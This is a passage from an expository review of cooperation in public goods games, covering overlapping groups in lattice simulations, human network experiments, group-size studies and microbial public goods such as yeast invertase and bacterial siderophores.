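In Peña and Rochat's simulations, unequal group sizes helped cooperators at low r and hindered them at high r. Cooperators gathered in small groups, where each contributor gets back more of its own contribution, while defectors persisted in large ones.

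An average of 50 per cent cooperation can arise in different ways in these simulations. When all players belonged to the same number of groups, cooperators and defectors usually coexisted. When there were hubs, nearly every run ended with a single strategy, so the average mostly reflected how often cooperators won.

### Changing the overlap alone

Researchers can vary how much groups overlap while keeping group size and the number of groups per player fixed. Peña and Rochat compared four structures in which each player belongs to five groups of five. Three came from applying the usual rule for forming groups to a ring, a square lattice and a random network, all with four neighbours per player. The fourth consisted of randomly drawn groups. Players could copy anyone in their groups. At every r/G tested, structures with more overlap generally had at least as much cooperation as those with less.

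Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, derived formulas for the effect under weak selection. For a player and two of its groups picked at random, their measure of overlap is the average fraction of one group's members who also belong to the other. For groups of five, it ranges from 0.2, when two groups never share more than one player, to 1, when the groups are identical.

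The table gives the results of their formulas for large versions of Peña and Rochat's four structures. Under the death–birth rule used here, players can copy anyone in their groups and are more likely to copy those who share several groups with them. Under the group-choice rule, a player chooses a group, favouring those with high average payoffs, and then copies a random member.

| Structure | Different partners | Overlap | Death–birth: r/G | Death–birth: β/γ | Group choice: r/G |
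|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn groups | 20 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 20 | 0.56 |
| Random network | 16 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 14.3 | 0.47 |
| Square lattice | 12 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 11.1 | 0.41 |
| Ring | 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 6.7 | 0.29 |

More overlap lowers the threshold under both rules. Group size is the same in every row, so r, r/G and β/γ all rank the structures in the same order.

Each player in the table plays 20 donation games. When groups are drawn at random, a player plays one game with each of 20 partners, and the death–birth threshold is β/γ = 20, the same as the 2006 rule for pairwise games with 20 neighbours. When groups overlap more, each player has fewer partners and plays more games with each. The death–birth formula depends on how many groups each pair of players shares, but not on how those pairs combine into groups. Pairwise games with the same partners, and the same number of games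 with each, would therefore have the same threshold.

In the earlier comparison with the focal version, overlap raised the death–birth threshold because it added games with players who could not be copied. Here the number of games stays at 20, and overlap means that they are played with fewer partners.

The group-choice rule has the lowest thresholds because it favours groups with more cooperators. Defectors earn more than cooperators within a group, but groups with more cooperators have higher average payoffs when r is above 1. A player who picks a successful group and then copies any of its members ignores the defectors' advantage inside the group. Wang and colleagues found that the synergy factor needed under this rule could be up to a hundred times lower than under other rules.

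When players instead pick a group at random and then compare payoffs within it, overlap has no effect under weak selection. With equal groups, the threshold is the same as for pairwise comparison on regular networks.

Peña and Rochat's simulations show that overlap can matter under comparison rules when payoffs strongly influence copying. But more overlap doesn't always increase cooperation. The kagome lattice has an overlap of 0.44 by Wang and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.36 for the square lattice. Yet cooperation was higher on the square lattice when Flores and colleagues simulated the version with overlapping groups, in which players copied only their nearest neighbours.

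Two other studies vary how groups are connected. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2025) combines pairwise games with group games and varies how much the pairwise links overlap with the groups. Cooperation rose with this overlap, most visibly when the two kinds of game were strongly coupled. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) compares groups that share a single member with groups connected by an extra hyperedge. The hyperedge favoured cooperation more when there were fewer groups than members per group.

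### Random groups of two to five players

Wei and colleagues simulated 1,000 players in randomly drawn groups, with group sizes from two to five. Each player belonged to about seven groups on average, and overlapping groups almost always shared just one player. At each step, a player looked at one of its groups and copied the highest earner there with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs.

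Cooperators survived at a lower r/G in larger groups than in pairs. In groups of three, they could not survive at r/G = 0.775 and barely survived at 0.825. In groups of four, they could not survive at 0.72 and barely survived at 0.77. Cooperation below r = G therefore doesn't require groups to overlap as heavily as they do on a lattice.

Wei and colleagues conclude that group interactions promote cooperation more effectively than pairwise ones. This advantage appears on the r/G scale, as it does on the square lattice, but the threshold for β/γ did not clearly fall with group size. It was between 6.9 and 9.4 in groups of three and between 7.7 and 10.0 in groups of four.

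The study's main purpose was to let the game change. Each group switched between a richer game and a poorer one, and the probability of playing the richer game next was the fraction of cooperators raised to a power α. A higher α makes the group more sensitive to defection. With α = 2, a pair with one defector has a 25 per cent chance of playing the richer game next, compared with 64 per cent for a group of five with one defector.

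The effect of sensitivity to defection, α, depended on whether cooperators could survive in the poorer game. If they could, a higher α generally increased cooperation, because groups of cooperators were the most likely to receive the higher returns. If they could not, a higher α made survival harder unless the richer game was much better. In groups of three with r/G = 0.8 in the poorer game, a higher α increased cooperation when the richer game added 0.09 to r/G, but made cooperation collapse when it added only 0.06.

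### Players who change their groups

Groups can also change because players choose new partners. *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (Miszczak, 2025) simulated players who each formed a group with a random selection of their neighbours. Most kept the same group throughout, but a fraction of "roaming" players redrew theirs with probability one half after each round. The lattice had 64 by 64 sites, and the noise was K = 0.5.

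Without roaming players, cooperators dominated above r = 3.5 when players chose from four neighbours and above r = 4.75 when they chose from eight. Adding roaming players to these local groups had at most a small effect. When players updated one at a time, the effect was weak with four neighbours and almost disappeared with eight.

The benefit was clearer when players could choose partners from the whole population, without being restricted by the lattice. Each player chose at least one and at most K partners, where K does not stand for the noise. Miszczak reports that for K above 3, having 10 to 50 per cent of players roam could lower the r needed for cooperators to dominate. In a direct comparison, however, 10 per cent roaming players increased cooperation, while 40 per cent made it rise more slowly with r than if nobody roamed. The best share of roaming players grew with K and hardly depended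 on population size.

Miszczak attributes the improvement to the diversity of groups and the ability to change them. Group size could also explain part of it, because many of the randomly chosen groups are small, and at r = 3.5 a contributor in a group of three or fewer gets back more than they put in. The simulations with partners from the whole population updated all players at once and lasted only about 2,000 steps, so their thresholds are less certain than those from larger and longer lattice simulations.

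Perc and colleagues describe a similar pattern among players who move at random across a plane and play with those within a certain distance. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate speed and an intermediate distance. Groups that change too often should harm cooperators, because they are effectively random.

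## Experiments with people and microbes

The models assume that players copy neighbours who earn more and that they use one strategy in all their games. Experiments with people give little support to either assumption. Most participants respond to what their neighbours contribute rather than to what those neighbours earn, and they treat separate groups differently when the rules let them. On most networks tested, cooperation declined much as it does in isolated groups, although it held steady when the benefit was large and people had few neighbours. Microbes fit the models better in one respect, because a cell with a higher payoff leaves more copies of itself.

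### Sharing a public good with network neighbours

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, placed 24 people at a time on an online network, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point gave 0.4 points each to the contributor and the five neighbours. Players earned only from the group centred on themselves, so this is the focal version with G = 6 and r = 2.4.

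The five networks differed mainly in clustering:

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Games with human players only |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two separate sets of twelve | 0.80 | 3 |
| Ring of tightly linked groups | 0.60 | 8 |
| The same ring with some links rewired | 0.41 | 4 |
| Random network | 0.09 | 4 |

Contributions fell similarly over the ten rounds on all five networks, with no significant differences between networks in any round. With three to eight games per network, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large effect is unlikely.

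This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. In donation-game terms, β/γ was 3.33, but the 2006 rule for death–birth updating requires more than 5 on a very large network with five neighbours each. The exact rule for a connected regular network of N players with k neighbours each is β/γ > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which gives a threshold of 7.9 for 24 players, so imitators would have stopped cooperating too. Participants also saw only their neighbours' contributions, not their payoffs, so they could not directly copy the better earners.

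Suri and Watts had a different reason to expect an effect. If people contribute more when their neighbours do, a tightly knit neighbourhood should keep contributions high. They tested this in 30 further games by giving four positions to programs that always contributed either everything or nothing. Programs that contributed everything raised the contributions of the 20 people, and programs that contributed nothing lowered them, but neither effect was consistently larger on clustered networks. With both kinds of program, a link between two of a program's neighbours made their contributions more alike, so clustering reinforced low contributions as well as high ones.

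In a last series of 20 games, the generous programs sat in two adjacent pairs. People next to two programs contributed more than people next to none, but less than people next to one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity nearby invites free-riding. People two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in the games without programs. Cooperation did not spread as it does on a lattice, where clusters of cooperators grow by converting the players at their edge, who then convert others.

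Cassar (2007) had earlier reported differences in cooperation between networks in prisoner's dilemmas with 18 people. Suri and Watts reply that these differences were already present in the opening rounds, before the network could have had much influence, and that populations that start with high cooperation tend to maintain it.

### Belonging to two groups at once

Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter (2003), in *Living in Two Neighborhoods*, tested overlap directly. They arranged 126 students in sets of nine, which can be pictured as three-by-three grids. Each student belonged to two groups of three, one with the others in the same row and one with the others in the same column. In each of 20 rounds, students received 20 tokens for each group, and every contributed token paid 0.6 to each of the three members, so r was 1.8. Another 48 students played the same game but each belonged to only one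 group of three.

Average contributions were almost identical in the two designs, so belonging to a second group neither protected nor harmed cooperation. Contributions began at about 60 per cent of the tokens, declined slowly until round 17 and ended at about 15 per cent.

The students could contribute different amounts to their two groups, and most did. For each extra token that the other members of the first group had contributed on average in the previous round, a student contributed about 0.75 tokens more to that group. An extra token in the second group raised the student's contribution to the first by only 0.02 tokens. About 11 per cent of students did not respond to their fellow members in this way. The 2013 version of *Living in Two Neighborhoods* adds a coordination game, in which most participants also adjusted to each group separately.

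Separate choices remove the link between groups that makes overlap matter in the models. A lattice player who turns to defection stops contributing to all five groups, so a bad experience in one group also harms the members of the other four. The students could stop contributing to one group and keep contributing to the other. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) notes that letting people decide separately about each neighbour has been found to raise cooperation on fixed networks, so requiring one choice for every game can affect how much people cooperate.

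The two-group design is a weak test of whether spatial structure can sustain cooperation. Each student had four partners and β/γ was 3, but the exact death–birth rule requires a ratio of 28 (r = 2.8) for nine players arranged this way. Contributions would also have declined among imitators, even if each had made a single choice for both groups.

### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

The largest experiments used pairwise dilemmas. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 people and put 625 of them on a 25 by 25 square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Each person played the same action against all their neighbours in a round. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator,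 and anyone who faced a defector earned nothing. After each round, participants saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

On both networks, cooperation dropped quickly from about 60 per cent to 40 and then fell slowly to about 30. Simulations had suggested that the uneven network would produce far more cooperation. The same people then played 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time, and cooperation was low from the start. This result is hard to interpret because everyone had already played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and may have learned to defect.

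The decline in cooperation on the lattice doesn't by itself contradict the Fermi rule. In the experiment, a defector earned 1.43 times as much from a cooperator as another cooperator did. In Szolnoki and Chen's simulations at K = 0.5, cooperators on the square lattice died out once this ratio exceeded about 1.07. People therefore cooperated more than the simulated players would have.

Individual choices are better evidence against imitation. Participants' next actions were predicted by their neighbours' actions and their own previous action, but not by the largest payoff difference they could see between cooperating and defecting neighbours. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected responded little to their neighbours, and if anything cooperated less when more neighbours had cooperated. An earlier lattice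 experiment, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had found this pattern, which researchers call moody conditional cooperation.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 people on square lattices, in 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 10 with changing ones. They found that people updated their strategies consistently across the two treatments, in a way that doesn't promote cooperation on networks. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* counts four experiments with at least 100 people on fixed, sparse networks and concludes that participants did not copy better-performing neighbours, even when they could see the payoffs.

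This behaviour also explains why network shape matters so little. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, and a person's chance of cooperating rises linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperate, then average cooperation in the next round depends only on the overall share of cooperators, not on where they are. A cluster raises cooperation among its members and lowers it by the same total amount elsewhere. This holds only roughly for moody players, because they respond differently after cooperating and after defecting. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) modelled a mixture of moody players, steady cooperators and steady defectors and predicted no network effect. The experiment with 1,229 people later found none.

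### Fixed networks that did sustain cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs too harsh for any network to support cooperation. They set out to test the rule that β/γ must exceed the number of neighbours, k.

In the first experiment, 109 students played on rings of about eight people, with two neighbours each and β/γ = 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the researchers reshuffled everyone's position each round. In the second, 1,163 people played online in games of about 24, which lasted 15 rounds and gave each player two, four or six neighbours and a β/γ of 2, 4 or 6.

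Each of these pairwise games has the same payoffs as a focal public goods game, apart from a change of scale. The table gives the matching synergy factor and the value that the death–birth rule requires on a large network:

| Neighbours | r when β/γ = 2 | r when β/γ = 4 | r when β/γ = 6 | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

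Three combinations exceed the requirement: two neighbours with a ratio of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a ratio of 6. The exact rule for 24 players gives the same three. Across these three combinations taken together, cooperation did not decline further in the second half, while it kept falling in the other six. Cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. When the researchers reshuffled players' positions in the three favourable combinations, cooperation declined in those games too.

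A fixed network can therefore help people cooperate, but it is less clear whether it does so for the reason the theory gives. The rule assumes imitation, and a match between the rule and the average outcome doesn't show that anyone imitated. The favourable combinations pair large benefits with few neighbours, which is also where reciprocity should work best, since one person's choice is a larger part of what each neighbour sees. The result held when Rand and colleagues controlled statistically for β/γ, but nine combinations are hardly enough to distinguish a sharp boundary at k from a gradual improvement as β/γ rises relative to k. The best evidence for a boundary is that final cooperation was higher above it than exactly on it (p = 0.034), with no significant difference between the games on it and those below it.

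The rule accounts for many of the earlier failures, including that of Suri and Watts. Rand and colleagues give β/γ = 2.67 for that experiment, which is the value for four neighbours rather than five, but the correct value of 3.33 is still too low. The rule doesn't account for the lattice of 625 people, where cooperation declined even though a generalised form of the rule gives a ratio of 5.67, well above the four neighbours each person had. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once. That is a fair criticism of a comparison between two networks, but chance seems unlikely to explain a steady decline among so many people.

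Traulsen and colleagues, whose earlier lattice experiment also found no benefit from fixed neighbours, offered another explanation, which is that people often switch strategy spontaneously. The basic simulations leave this out. Spontaneous switching puts defectors inside clusters of cooperators and prevents either strategy from disappearing for good, so it would blur the simulations' sharp thresholds.

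### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compared overlapping group games with the pairwise games that have the same payoffs. Each tested some of the ingredients:

| Experiment | Kind of game | One choice for all games? | Neighbours' payoffs visible? | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | Groups, focal version | Yes | No | Network shape |
| Falk and colleagues | Groups of three | No, one per group | No | One group or two |
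| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Pairs | Yes | Yes | Lattice or uneven network; fixed or changing neighbours |
| Rand and colleagues | Pairs | Yes | Yes | Benefit, number of neighbours; fixed or changing neighbours |

In a direct test, one set of participants would each play in five overlapping groups on a square lattice with r = 3. Another set would play donation games with the same twelve partners, with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, twice with eight of them and once with the other four. The payoff calculations show that every combination of choices would pay the same in both treatments, so simulated players would behave identically. Any difference in people's behaviour between the treatments would have to come from how they understand a common pool as opposed to a list of partners. A third treatment, with donation games between nearest neighbours only, would measure the effect of the eight additional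 partners.

### Group size and the return per person

Economists have also studied group size, using isolated groups without any network. They call r/G the marginal per capita return. The result largely depends on whether the experimenter enlarges the group while keeping r constant, which lowers the return per person, or while keeping r/G constant, which raises the total return.

In *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, Shank, Kashima and colleagues did both in one experiment. They had 390 people play 31 rounds in groups of two or five, contributing all or nothing each round. The last column of the table converts their settings into β/γ.

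| Group | r | r/G | Average cooperation | β/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1.2 | 0.60 | 35% | 1.5 |
| Five people, same r | 1.2 | 0.24 | 16% | 1.3 |
| Five people, same r/G | 3.0 | 0.60 | 60% | 6 |
| Two people | 1.6 | 0.80 | 63% | 4 |
| Five people, same r | 1.6 | 0.32 | 24% | 1.9 |
| Five people, same r/G | 4.0 | 0.80 | 61% | 16 |

When the synergy factor r was held constant, larger groups cooperated less than smaller ones. When r/G, the return to each member of a group of size G per unit contributed, was held constant, larger groups cooperated more if that return was low and about as much if it was high.

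Much of this pattern tracks the ratio β/γ. Cooperation was between 16 and 35 per cent in the three treatments with a ratio below 2 and about 60 per cent in the three with a ratio of 4 or more. Raising the ratio from 4 to 16 made no visible difference. Group size may also have a separate effect, since pairs with a ratio of 1.5 cooperated more than groups of five with a ratio of 1.9, but six treatments are too few to separate the two effects.

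The older experiments that Shank and colleagues review fit the same interpretation. Isaac and Walker compared groups of four and ten. At a return of 0.30 per person, the larger groups contributed more, and β/γ is 1.3 for groups of four and 3.9 for groups of ten. At a return of 0.75, group size had little effect, and the ratios are 9 and 27. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of 4 to 100 people and again found that size mattered at low returns but not at high ones.

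Yamagishi instead held r constant in groups of 2 to 501 people. Cooperation fell as groups grew, with most of the drop among groups smaller than ten. The ratio β/γ also falls mostly among small groups. At r = 1.6, for example, it drops from 4 in pairs to 1.7 in groups of ten, and it never falls below 1.6.

Games that people play only once give similar results and avoid the complications of repeated play. At a return of 0.5 per person, online groups of forty contributed more than groups of four. In an N-person prisoner's dilemma, each player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the others to share, which fixes β/γ at 3 for any group size, and groups of eleven cooperated less than pairs. Larger groups cooperated more when their size increased the total benefit of each contribution and less when it didn't. The lattice simulations suggest the same pattern once r/G is converted into β/γ.

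People and the simulated players in lattice models may reach similar results in different ways. Shank and colleagues reproduced their results with simulated players who weighed their own earnings, the earnings of others and equality. Of the 67 combinations of weights they tried, the only one that matched gave the most weight to others' earnings and the least to the player's own. Players in the lattice models have no concern for others.

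### Secreted enzymes and the reach of diffusion

Microbes can play public goods games without understanding them or caring about fairness, because cells that do well divide more often and pass their strategy to their offspring. Reproduction therefore has the same role as imitation in the lattice models. The public good is often a chemical that some cells release and all can use, as in the three-microbe example of Perc and colleagues.

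Baker's yeast secretes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose just outside the cell. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, estimated that a producer takes up only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases and that the rest diffuses away. In well-mixed cultures, producers and non-producers coexisted, which does not happen at any r in a linear public goods game with random groups. Coexistence arises in yeast because additional glucose speeds up growth by smaller and smaller amounts, so the small share that producers keep helps them most when they are rare.

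Perc and colleagues suggest that measuring the benefit and cost functions could show whether pairwise or group interactions govern a colony. By the condition for splitting a group game, pairwise games suffice if the return is linear but not if it is curved, as it is in yeast.

In a microbial colony on a surface, a producer's effective group is the set of cells that its chemical reaches before other cells absorb it or it breaks down, rather than a group assigned by an experimenter. The groups of neighbouring producers overlap, but the benefit to a cell decreases with its distance from the producer instead of ending at a fixed border.

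Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, worked out when natural selection favours producers in such a colony. Let b be the total benefit from one producer's output and c its cost. Let φ₀ be the fraction of the output that the producer itself absorbs, and φ₁ the average fraction that each of its nearest neighbours absorbs. In a large colony under death–birth updating and weak selection, production is favoured when:

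b(φ₀ + φ₁) > c

As in the lattice calculations, benefits to more distant cells give producers no advantage on average, so the condition does not include those benefits. Slow diffusion helps producers because it keeps more of the good close to its source.

The overlapping game on the square lattice is a special case of this model. A cooperator's contributions move in two steps, first to the centre of each of its groups and then to a random member of that group. The producer gets back 20 per cent of the total, each nearest neighbour and each diagonal player gets 8 per cent, and each player two steps away in a straight line gets 4 per cent. With r as the total benefit per unit of cost, the condition reproduces the thresholds from the earlier calculations:

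| How the benefit spreads | Producer's share | Each nearest neighbour's share | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (focal version) | 20% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Two steps (overlapping version) | 20% | 8% | 3.57 |
| Far enough that each gets 1% | 1% | 1% | 50 |

Overlap therefore acts like faster diffusion, so it raises the threshold under this rule. Death–birth updating also suits microbes better than it suits people, because when a cell dies, its neighbours can grow into the space it leaves.

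*Viscous medium promotes cooperation in the pathogenic bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Kümmerli and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment that varied diffusion. *P. aeruginosa* releases siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can take it up. Mutants that make no siderophores can use those of other cells. The researchers grew both types in media of different thickness and found that a thicker medium slowed the spread of siderophores and improved the growth of producers relative to the mutants. They give two reasons, which correspond to the two fractions in the model: producers recover more of their own siderophores, and more of the rest goes to nearby relatives, which are also producers.

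The thicker medium slowed the bacteria as well as the molecules. Producers may have gained because the public good stayed close to them, because their offspring did, or both. Changing the thickness alone cannot separate these effects, but lattice simulations can do so by varying the ranges of interaction and imitation independently.
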